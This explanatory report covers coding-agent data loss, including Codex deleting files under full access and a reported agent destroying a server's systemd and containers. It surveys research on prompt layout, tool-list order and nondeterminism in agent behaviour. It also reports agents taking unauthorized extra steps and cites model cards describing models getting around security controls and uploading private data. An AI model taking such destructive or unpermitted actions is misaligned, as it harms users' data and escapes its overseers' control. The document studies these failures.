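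According to the GPT-5.3-Codex card, users can approve running commands with full access when the model cannot run them successfully in the sandbox. OpenAI therefore offers the riskier setting when the safer one blocks the work, so user carelessness is not the only reason for full access. A contributor to the *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* thread argues that moving and deleting files is a core part of a coding agent's work, so the product itself should guard against predictable mistakes. The suggestions include moving deleted files to the Recycle Bin, showing a preview before large deletions and requiring confirmation before the agent deletes a folder and its contents. With most of these changes, full access could remain useful while one wrong path would do much less damage.

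The fairest reading is that the model made the mistake and full access let it cause severe damage. At PocketOS, three companies could blame one another. Here OpenAI had built the model, the agent program and the permission settings, so it bears most of the responsibility under either explanation. Sottiaux more or less accepted this in a statement that promised changes to the product and did not use users' choice of full access as an excuse.

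The training and the sandbox also protect against different losses. Anna's corrected price was inside the project, where the sandbox lets the agent change anything, so she depends on the training to keep the model from undoing her edits. Shumer's home folder was outside any project, so a sandbox would have protected it whatever the model did.

### GPT-6 Astra and later reports

OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as Sol. In realistic tests of browsing and office work, Astra was also significantly less likely to take unauthorized or destructive actions, including ones that lose data. OpenAI added automated monitoring for misaligned behavior wherever customers use Astra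 with tools.

Astra had half as many flags as Sol, which is a substantial improvement, but Sol had done worse than GPT-5.5. If Sol's rate was double GPT-5.5's, Astra's is only back to the April level. The flags also cover more than deletions. In the earlier cards, severe cases included getting around security controls and uploading private data, so the total could halve while accidental deletions stayed the same. And if the monitor tends to miss honest mistakes, its flag count is a poor measure of whether they have become rarer.

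The overview also gives only the ratio of flags, not their number. At the 0.01% rate in the GPT-5.5 card, 54,000 tasks would produce about five severe cases, and a fall from five to two or three could easily be chance. Sol's rate was higher, and "higher-severity" may include milder grades, so the real numbers are probably large enough for the fall to be meaningful.

Users have continued to report damage from newer models. *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a bug report by lasertiger, concerns an agent using GPT-6 Sol at medium reasoning effort. The report's title also claims that the agent ran random scripts and that the episode cost more than 10,000 dollars. systemd is the program that starts and manages everything else on most Linux servers, and containers are the sealed packages in which many servers run their software. A single complaint can't show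 whether GPT-6 models cause such damage more or less often than GPT-5.6 did. If the account is accurate, this is again an error that the overwrite test doesn't measure, because the user asked for a restart and the agent went on to damage the server.

Codex still lets users set the limits on its file and network access on macOS, Linux and Windows, according to *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, November 18, 2026).

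## How the spacing and order of examples change a model's output

Developers often put a few worked examples in a prompt to show the model what kind of answer they want. Google's argument about variable output relies on the effect of the spacing and order of these *few-shot examples*. Experiments since 2021 confirm that both can change the response, although some exaggerate the effect. Most of these experiments counted wrong answers to test questions, but tests on agents show that the order and wording of a tool list can change which tool the agent calls. No experiment appears to show that a change of layout alone made an agent do damage.

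### Tokens, probabilities and close decisions

Before a model processes a prompt, software splits the text into *tokens* (words, parts of words, punctuation marks or blank space) and replaces each with a number. In many models, "delete" at the start of a line and "delete" after a space are different tokens, and so are a single and a double line break. A change in spacing that a person would hardly notice can therefore give the model a different sequence of numbers.

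From that sequence, the model computes a score *s* for every token that could come next. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token) = e^s(token) ÷ the sum of e^s over all tokens

Every earlier token, even one that carries no meaning, can influence the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. Training leads the model to produce similar scores for prompts that mean the same thing, but it doesn't guarantee identical ones.

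Suppose a developer builds an agent that tidies a mailbox. The prompt contains eight example emails, each followed by the right action. The developer can arrange them in 40,320 orders without changing the examples themselves. With one order, the model gives "archive" a probability of 0.52 and "delete" 0.48 for a certain email. If the program always picks the more probable action, the agent archives the email. Another order shifts each probability by 3 percentage points, to 0.49 and 0.51, and the agent deletes it.

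The same change in order would not alter the agent's choice if the model strongly preferred one action. The gap between two actions' scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the new order moved archive's lead over delete from ln(0.52/0.48) = 0.08 to ln(0.49/0.51) = −0.04, a drop of 0.12. If "archive" had started with a probability of 0.95, the same drop would have left it at about 0.944, and the agent would still have archived the email. Always taking the likelier action also turns a small change in probability into a complete switch from archiving to deleting. If the program instead picks at random according to the probabilities, as many do, the new order raises deletions only from 48% of runs to 51%.

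### The founding experiments

In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on tasks such as classifying movie reviews as positive or negative. They took ten sets of four example reviews and tried all 24 orders of each set on the smallest of the three versions of GPT-3 they tested. Reordering the examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than chance, to 93.4%. One prompt with two examples scored 88.5% with the negative review first and 51.3% with the positive review first.

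Three tendencies explain much of this:

- *Majority-label bias* favors answers that are frequent in the prompt. On factual questions with four examples, GPT-3 repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, although that was correct only 24.7% of the time.
- *Recency bias* favors answers near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and one negative review, GPT-3 labeled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, so the last example outweighed the other three.
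- *Common-token bias* favors words that were frequent in the training data. When sorting texts by topic, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times more often than "artist", although the two were equally common in the test.

In the mailbox example, a prompt that ends with several deleted emails could push the agent toward deleting the next one.

Even when a prompt biased GPT-3 toward one label, the model could often still tell positive reviews from negative ones. With one prompt that made it answer "positive" too readily, Zhao and colleagues reached 94% accuracy by accepting that answer only when its probability was above 68%, instead of 50%.

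Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found no order of examples that works well everywhere. They tested all 24 orders of four example reviews on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. An order that scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 scored 51.6% on the next size down. The accuracy rankings of the orders for a small and a large GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05. Most of the bad orders made the model give one label far too often, as recency and majority-label bias would predict. *Order Matters* (2025), which compares reordering examples with choosing different ones, also reports that universally good orders are hard to find.

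On some tasks, larger models were less sensitive to the order of examples. For movie reviews, the accuracy of the smaller GPT-3 had a standard deviation of 10.7 points, compared with 0.6 for the largest. On a harder task, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, the largest still varied by 7.3 points. Lu and colleagues tried fewer orders on the largest model because it was expensive to run, but the difference between the tasks suggests that large models become stable where they are already confident. Zhao and colleagues' most dramatic figures come from a small model.

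Spacing got its own study when Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the examples and their order fixed and varied only the formatting. They wrote a grammar of plausible formats, with rules for separators, spaces, capital letters and numbering, and applied it to 53 tasks. Some of the largest effects they list came from a single kind of change:

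| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Add a space after each double colon | 7.6% | 63.8% |
| Remove the space after each double colon (another task) | 41.8% | 61.6% |
| Put "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" in lower case | 61.4% | 71.4% |

The task in the first row has four possible answers, so random guessing would score 25%. A score of 4.3% suggests that the format pushed the model toward particular wrong answers. The second and third rows show why a rule such as "always leave a space" would not help. Over two successive format changes, accuracy moved in the same direction both times only about as often as chance would predict, so a developer can't reliably improve a format one step at a time.

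Typical effects were much smaller. Across models and tasks, the median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points. For GPT-3.5, the median gap between the best and worst of 320 formats was 6.4 points, and the largest was 56. Testing more formats can widen this kind of gap but never narrow it, so it reflects extreme cases better than ordinary variation.

### One character between examples

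Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character between examples. They tried 30 separators, including a comma, a hash sign and a line break, on three multiple-choice tests: MMLU (many school and university subjects), CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge (science). The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst separators. They ran GPT-4o only on MMLU.

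| Model | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 29.1 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 | 40.0 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 | 16.4 | 10.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.5 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | | |

Three separators account for most of the gap between GPT-4o's best and worst scores. It scored 33.0% with a question mark, 48.9% with a colon, 61.0% with an exclamation mark, and between 65.1% and 78.6% with the other 27 separators. On CommonsenseQA, the question mark alone accounts for most of Gemma's gap. Gemma scored 65.0% with it and between 79.0% and 81.4% with the other separators. A question mark right after an example answer may read as doubt about that answer, so it isn't a perfectly neutral separator.

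To find out how separators affect a model's output, Su and colleagues had Llama 8B find a key among the examples and copy the matching value. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. They estimated how much *attention* the model gave each key, meaning how strongly that part of the prompt influenced the output. The correct key received 25% more attention with a line break than with a space. This is consistent with attention causing the better answers, but doesn't prove it. Line breaks mark boundaries in much of the text that models train on, so they probably make it easier to tell where one example ends.

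Su and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning a model on varied separators does not help, but a small Llama model fine-tuned on ordinary data had almost no sensitivity left to remove. Its MMLU scores varied by only about 1 point across all 30 separators. They don't report how much the same model varied before fine-tuning, but the 1-point gap shows that large swings are not inevitable, even in a small model.

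### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Some of the measured sensitivity may come from how the tests are scored. Suppose the correct answer is B, and the scoring program accepts only a response that begins with "B". If a new format leads the model to write "The answer is (B)", the program marks it wrong, and measured accuracy falls even though the model chose the same option. Other scoring programs compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options instead of having it write an answer, and the option with the highest probability may not be the one it would have written.

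In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 versions of each prompt. They scored the answers with a rigid program and with another language model that judged their meaning. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across prompts was 28 percentage points with the rigid program and 0.5 with the model judge. People who checked a sample of answers mostly agreed with the judge. On mathematics, where the rigid program could recognize equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similarly stable results.

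This is a strong objection to the headline figures, and it may apply to GPT-4o's 33%. Su and colleagues found that the standard program misread GPT-4o's answers, so they wrote their own pattern for extracting them. The objection is weaker against the work on example order, because Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and the answer format, not the order of examples, and because a model that labels nearly every review negative has made a real mistake however its answers are scored.

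In the human check by Hua and colleagues, the answers to 73% of the questions were either right under all 12 prompts or wrong under all 12. The share was 52% on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. They take this as a sign of stability, but the prompt still changed whether the model was right on about a quarter of the questions overall and nearly half of the GPQA questions.

Average accuracy can hide such changes. Suppose the mailbox agent handles 90 of 100 emails correctly with either of two layouts, and gets a different ten wrong with each. Its accuracy is the same, but the layout determines whether it handles 20 of the emails correctly. A developer comparing two models may care only about the average, but the owner of the mailbox also cares which emails disappear.

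*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) repeated this kind of test on 12 newer open-weight models (models anyone can download). Each answered 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 set-ups without few-shot examples. Gemma 4 31B scored between 31% and 89%, depending on the set-up. The scoring method mattered most, which supports Hua and colleagues, but the order of the answer options also had an effect. In the standard set-up, the models got about 75% of the questions right on average, but only 60% stayed right through all six orders. The program always took the most likely token, so random sampling can't explain the difference.

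Other recent work suggests smaller effects. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that sensitivity falls with model size and fine-tuning, and drops substantially when a prompt contains one example instead of none. The finding about size conflicts with Su and colleagues' results for Llama, perhaps because the two studies changed different things. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tests whether models can judge if one sentence follows from another. It finds that minor rewording has a small but measurable effect, but does not test example order.

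There seems to be no comparable 2026 measurement of example order or separators on a leading reasoning model. Such a model writes a long intermediate text before it answers. This could cancel a small effect of the layout by giving the model more chances to reach the right answer, or amplify the effect if a different first sentence leads to a different line of argument. Without such a measurement, the large swings found from 2021 to 2025 are a poor guide to how the best current models behave.

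### Changing the examples given to an agent

Experiments that run the whole agent loop are more relevant to accidents than test questions are. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, studied ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between written thoughts and actions. The agent worked in a simulated household described in text, with tasks such as putting a spray bottle on the toilet. Its prompt normally contained two solved examples of the same type of task. The table gives the percentage of tasks it completed:

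| Change to the examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| Reverse the order of the guidance | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Replace names with synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
| Use two examples of a different task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

Of these changes, reversing the guidance comes closest to changing only the order, and it made little difference. GPT-4 and Claude each attempted only 60 tasks, so a change of 6.6 points is four tasks and could easily be due to chance.

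The synonyms had a much larger effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The examples now mentioned an oven and a cupboard, while the household still contained a microwave and a cabinet. The agent may have copied object names from the examples that didn't match its surroundings, which would be an environment-sensing error caused by the prompt. Every model did worse when given examples of a different task, and Verma and colleagues concluded that the agents were mostly imitating similar examples rather than reasoning about the task. However, this result is not evidence of sensitivity to format, because examples of a different task also carry different information.

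In one test, the prompt contained six examples, one for each type of task. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best when the relevant example came last, which is consistent with recency bias.

These agents' failures caused no damage. The simulated household returned the message "Nothing happens." when an agent tried an impossible action, and the researchers measured how many tasks were completed, not how much damage was done. All four models are also very old now.

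### The order and wording of tool lists

The Codex prompt that Bolin described consists mainly of instructions, a tool list and the user's request. For an agent like this, the order and wording of the tool list may affect its output more than the order of examples does.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, tested seven models on ten groups of five interchangeable tools, such as five weather services. They ran each request five times and rotated the list so that every tool came first once. They measured position bias as the share of choices that would have to move to other positions for all five positions to be chosen equally often. A model that always picked the first tool would score 0.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.50, which would mean picking the first tool about 70% of the time if it treated the other four equally. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.42 and Qwen3 235B only 0.17. Order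 mattered most when no tool stood out, a situation similar to the close decision between "archive" and "delete". The bias remained even though the models wrote brief reasoning before each choice.

Wording can have an even larger effect. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that some edits to a tool's description alone made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 7B use the tool up to ten times as often.

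*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) reports the most careful recent test. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting models to tools. The researchers gave five models from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a choice of equivalent tools that differed in one detail. They switched the models' extended reasoning off or to its minimum, rotated the order of the tools, and used a statistical model to separate the effect of each detail from that of position.

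The largest effects came from the *parameters*, the named fields that the agent fills in when it calls a tool. Changing them multiplied a tool's odds of being chosen by a median of about 46, compared with about 4 for changing the name of the server that offers the tool. Given two identical email tools, a model should pick each about half the time. When one tool's field for the recipient was `recipient_id` instead of `to`, the models picked that tool in 1 to 10% of trials. With `receiver`, they picked it in 35 to 51%. The models probably avoided `recipient_id` because it suggests an account number rather than an email address. That is a sensible reading, so the result is better described as sensitivity to meaning than to format. When the tools differed only in their names, the models often picked the first.

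Li and colleagues also found that order decided between equally good tools but did not override a clear requirement. When the user asked to copy somebody in on an email and only one tool could do that, all five models picked that tool, even when it came second.

Smaller models may be less reliable. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), two small OpenAI models favored the first of two identical listings over the second by 72 percentage points. In another test, one tool's description contained praise, but the tool's limit was too low for the request. One of the two models favored whichever tool was listed second by 71 points, so the order of the list strongly affected whether it chose a tool that could do the job.

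The wording of a request can also change whether an agent calls a tool at all. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) measured how often models called tools under several wordings of the same request. For Qwen2.5 72B, the rate differed by 99 percentage points between wordings in one set of tasks. The difference fell to zero when the researchers removed the clause about the answer's format and ended every wording with the same sentence. The model may have treated the clause as an instruction to answer immediately. Such a change could lead to an accident if the agent skips a tool that checks, for example, whether a folder exists.

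*OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a test of agents that operate a computer, found that shuffling an alphabetical tool list substantially changed their performance. But poorer performance usually means unfinished tasks rather than accidental actions, and choosing tools consistently would not prevent the wrong-target errors that Suresh Babu and Indukuri measured.

### From a wrong answer to a harmful action

Studies have established that a prompt's layout could change the answers of models released between 2020 and 2025, and that the order of a tool list can change which tool an agent calls, mostly when several tools do the same job. But none of these studies measured damage, such as deleted files or messages sent to the wrong person, so they provide no direct evidence that layout causes harmful actions.

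The incidents don't fill this gap, because none of the deletions by Gemini CLI, Claude Code, Cursor, Codex or Replit's agent is known to have been caused by the layout of a prompt. This is only weak evidence against such a cause, since nobody reported testing for it and a log can't show what the agent would have done with a different prompt. Still, most of these incidents have a better explanation. For example, changing the order of Claude's tools would not have revealed that Grigorev's state file listed the live platform. Backticks did contribute to the Codex deletion of August 2026, but through their effect on Bash rather than on the model.

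Prompt layout could plausibly contribute to accidental actions indirectly. Two tools that both "remove" a file may look equivalent in a list, although one moves it to a recycle bin and the other erases it. If the model is about equally likely to choose either tool, their order in the list could determine whether the user can get the file back. Lima and colleagues saw their robots respond to differences in the content of prompts, not their layout, so their findings don't settle the question.

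Researchers could test the link with fairly few resources. They could freeze an agent's run just before a risky step, as *MIRAGE-Bench* does, then change only the prompt's spacing or the order in which it lists the tools, and count the destructive actions in a sandbox. They would also need to repeat the original prompt many times, since an agent can act differently on the same prompt.

### Calibration, averaging, fixed templates and instructions

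*Calibration* estimates how much a prompt biases a model toward each answer, then corrects for that bias. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 the usual examples followed by a review that said only "N/A". An unbiased model should give "positive" a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave it 61.8%. The method divides each answer's probability for a real review by its probability for the "N/A" review. If a real review gets 60% for "positive" and 40% for "negative", the results are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the corrected answer is "negative". With four examples, calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting news stories from 61.0% to 85.9%.

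Calibration is harder to apply to an agent. The program needs the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide. The method also assumes that all answers should be equally likely when the input is empty, whereas an agent that receives an empty email should do nothing. Calibration also solves only part of the problem, since Lu and colleagues found that even after calibration, accuracy still varied a lot with the order of the examples.

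"Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them" proposes a way to choose a good order for the examples. The model generates its own unlabeled test inputs, and the method prefers orders under which the model's answers are spread evenly across the possible labels. This improved accuracy by a relative 13%. An even spread suits movie reviews, about half of which are positive. It could be a bad choice for an agent sorting a mailbox, where it might mean deleting half the mail.

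*Averaging* means asking the model the same question in several layouts and combining the answers. Suppose the mailbox agent wrongly chooses "delete" in 20% of layouts, and the errors are independent. A majority vote over five layouts would lower the error rate to 5.8%. If the agent deleted only when all five answers agreed, and otherwise asked the user, the rate would fall to 0.03%. Real errors are not independent, because a model that misunderstands an email in one layout will probably misunderstand it in the others. Five queries also cost about five times as much as one, so the method makes most sense for actions that the agent can't undo.

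A *fixed template* removes the variation instead of averaging it. The developer picks one order and one set of separators, tests them, and has the program build every prompt the same way. Sclar and colleagues recommend that researchers report results over a range of formats, but accept a single format for a finished system if it works well enough. The mailbox developer then needs to test only one of the 40,320 orders. However, a fixed template can introduce the same bias into every prompt, and an order that works for one model may fail with the next, so the developer should repeat the tests after every change of model. The template also can't control the user's wording or the text that tools return.

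Keeping a fixed order conflicts with one remedy for biased tool choice. Blankenstein and colleagues suggest shuffling the list of tools, or filtering out unsuitable tools and then picking one of the rest at random. This is fair to competing weather services, which was their main concern. If the tools can destroy data, however, it would replace a consistent preference with an unpredictable choice, and the developer would do better to remove the more dangerous tool from the list.

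Using instructions instead of examples avoids the effects of example order and spacing, but it has other drawbacks. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* found that models were more sensitive to changes in the prompt with no examples than with one. A single clause about answer format could also stop Qwen2.5 72B from calling its tool.

A developer can also keep the examples and add an instruction that tells the model which character separates them. When Su and colleagues did this, average accuracy rose on all three tests, by up to 27.9 points, but accuracy with the worst separator improved less. For Llama 70B on MMLU, the lowest score stayed at 64%. For Llama 8B on CommonsenseQA, where the average rose most, the gap between the best and worst separator grew from 29 to 46 points. A developer who adds such an instruction should therefore still keep to one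 separator and test it.

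## Why the same agent acts differently on the same task

A model can produce different text each time it receives the same prompt, mainly because the program picks tokens at random, but also because of tiny rounding differences in the computers that run the model. When the text differs, the agent may run a different command, so fixing the layout of a prompt doesn't make an agent repeatable. This variation makes dangerous errors harder to find in testing, though not necessarily more frequent.

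### Sampling and temperature

Developers control the randomness with a setting called *temperature*. The program divides every score *s* by the temperature T before it computes the probabilities:

p(token) = e^(s/T) ÷ the sum of e^(s/T) over all tokens

A low temperature widens the gaps between scores, so the likeliest token wins more often. Suppose the mailbox agent can only archive or delete an email. The table shows how often it deletes the email when the decision is close (48% at a temperature of 1) and when the model clearly prefers archiving:

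| Temperature | Close decision | Clear preference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 19% |
| 1 | 48% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 31% | almost 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

The formula doesn't work at a temperature of zero, so programs treat that setting as an instruction to take the most likely token every time. But Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that users can't set the temperature of reasoning models.

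### Differences that remain at temperature zero

The same prompt often gives different text even at temperature zero, when the text should always be the same. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different results when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 and adds the 4s one at a time, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000 each time and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8 and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

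A model's scores come from enormous numbers of such additions. To save time, servers process requests from many users together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch can change how the chip splits up each sum. A user's result can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published this explanation in September 2025 in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The lab found that the result of a multiplication changed with the size of the batch, but stayed the same when it ran one multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip. The second finding counts against a common earlier explanation, that the chip's parallel processors might add numbers in whatever order they finish.

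The lab then sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, but the model predicts each token from the text before it, so this difference in wording could affect everything that followed. When the lab switched to *batch-invariant* routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

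Hardware matters too. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of chip, two numbers of chips and three batch sizes. They also compared number formats. BF16, the common choice, is less precise than FP16, and FP32 is much more precise than either. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, for a reasoning model and an ordinary one on two mathematics tests:

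| Model and test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

The usually quoted 9-point variation is from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points. The same model's score varied by about 1 point on the 500 problems of MATH500. The text varied more than the scores. The length of the reasoning model's answer to a given AIME problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

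Rounding can change the output only where two tokens are almost equally likely. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, while on another "have" was just ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Reasoning models had many such near-ties, and their long answers give the outputs more chances to diverge.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the rounding differences to the order in which parallel computations run. Thinking Machines Lab considers this explanation incomplete and quotes a sentence from their paper as an example of it. The dispute doesn't affect the paper's measurements, because Yuan and colleagues varied the batch size and hardware directly.

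An agent's tools can also make its behavior vary. A web search may return different pages on Tuesday than on Monday, and many commands print the time. Once a tool returns different results in two runs, the runs no longer have the same prompt.

### From a different word to a different command

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how this variation affects programming agents. They used SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 real problem reports from software projects. They ran three open-weight models in two scaffolds, at each model's recommended temperature and at zero, and repeated everything ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

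In one task, the agent had to add a method to the Paginator class in the web framework Django. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens and described the task correctly. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and later inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole folder, looked at the code more carefully and solved the task.

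Repeated runs of the same task usually diverge within the first 1% of their length. For DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for programming, the median split came at token 5 at its recommended temperature of 1 and at token 56 at temperature zero. Lowering the temperature delayed the split but did not make the scores steadier. When Bjarnason and colleagues set the temperature to zero for Qwen3-32B, the standard deviation of its scores with one of the scaffolds rose from 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points. Across the combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, the gap between the best and worst of ten overall scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

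The overall score varies by only a few points between runs because it is an average over 500 tasks, in which lucky and unlucky results largely cancel out. The result on a single task can vary much more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, found the largest differences between runs on complex tasks that involve several applications. In one of its expense tasks, Opus and Qwen had the same best score of 0.80, but Qwen could not repeat it reliably.

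### Random and repeatable errors

An average success rate can't show whether an agent fails unpredictably or always fails on the same tasks. Yao and Shinn's team at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, introduced a measure for this called *pass^k*, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of the same task. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, estimate it by running each task n times and counting the successes, c:

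pass^k = the average over all tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. If an agent succeeds in three of four runs, three of the six pairs of runs contain only successes, so its estimated pass^2 for the task is 3/6, or 0.5. A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that *at least one* of k runs succeeds.

Two agents can both succeed 90% of the time but differ in how predictable they are. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on each task, while the predictable agent always succeeds on the same 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

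| | Erratic agent | Predictable agent |
|---|---|---|
| pass^1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass^8 | 0.9⁸ = 0.43 | 0.90 |
| pass@8 | almost 1 | 0.90 |
| Majority of three runs is wrong | 2.8% | 10% |

If a user gives each agent 1,000 different tasks once, both will make about 100 mistakes. The randomness matters when somebody relies on past experience. Suppose the user watches an agent do a weekly cleanup correctly three times and then lets it run unattended. If the files and instructions stay the same, the predictable agent will do the job correctly again, but the erratic agent still has a 10% chance of getting it wrong.

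Repeatable errors are also easier to fix, because a developer can reproduce the failure and then block that kind of task or repair the cause. However, running the task again can help only if the agent's errors vary between runs.

Real agents make both kinds of error. Bjarnason and colleagues' figures for two of their agents show how many tasks each one would be expected to solve in all, some or none of five runs:

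| Agent | All five | Some | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, temperature 1 | 15.5% | 37.4% | 47.1% |
| Devstral 2, temperature 0.2 | 49.1% | 27.1% | 23.8% |

DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run. If it had the same 34.4% chance on every task, it would solve only 0.5% of them five times in a row. It actually did so for 15.5%, so much of its success and failure depends on the task. But on more than a third of the tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

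The original τ-bench figures show the same mixture. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records and changes a database, which must end up in the correct state. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs on shopping tasks. Its pass^8 was about 25%, whereas purely random errors would have given 2%. Some of the variation came from the simulated customer, which was another language model and could word the same request differently each time.

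Agents now succeed in more than 80% of single runs on the older τ-bench tasks, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*. A newer version is much harder. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, built 97 banking tasks in which the agent must first find the relevant rules, and even some of its tools, in 698 documents. Sierra has since tested newer models:

| Model | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
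| GPT-5.2, March 2026 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5, later in 2026 | 37.4% | 20.6% |

The chance of four successes in a row (pass^4) rose faster than the chance of one (pass^1), so GPT-5.5 was more consistent as well as more capable. Sierra had probably also changed how the agents could search the documents, so the model may not account for all of the improvement. Consistency doesn't always rise with the average success rate. Shi and colleagues report that at launch no agent had a higher pass^1 than GPT-5.2, but its pass^4 was 9.3%, well below the highest, 13.4%. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* also reports that some lower-scoring models were much more consistent.

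Some of these failures are accidental actions. Sierra found that many models completed the right steps and then took extra ones without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer needed a replacement card. But pass^k counts a harmful extra step and an unfinished task as the same failure, so it can't measure how often agents do damage.

When an agent usually succeeds, repeatable errors can account for most of its remaining failures. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September on 21 programming tasks that use Ruby on Rails, a web framework, with three runs per task. It succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, and three of the five failures were on the one task it never solved. That is too few to establish a pattern, but a developer who looked only at the 92% average wouldn't know that one task had failed every time.

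### Measuring consistency beyond success and failure

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where possible. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, which require web searches and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. (They dropped another 24 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in them.)

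Their score for *outcome consistency* is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of successful runs. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The predictable agent above would score 1 and the erratic agent 0.64. With only five runs, chance would raise the erratic agent's expected score to 0.71, so the measure slightly overstates consistency.

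Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest models did not reliably do better on both tests. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more between runs. Rounding does not account for all of the variation, because the reasoning models kept their default temperature settings, the web can change between runs, and τ-bench's simulated customer can vary its wording.

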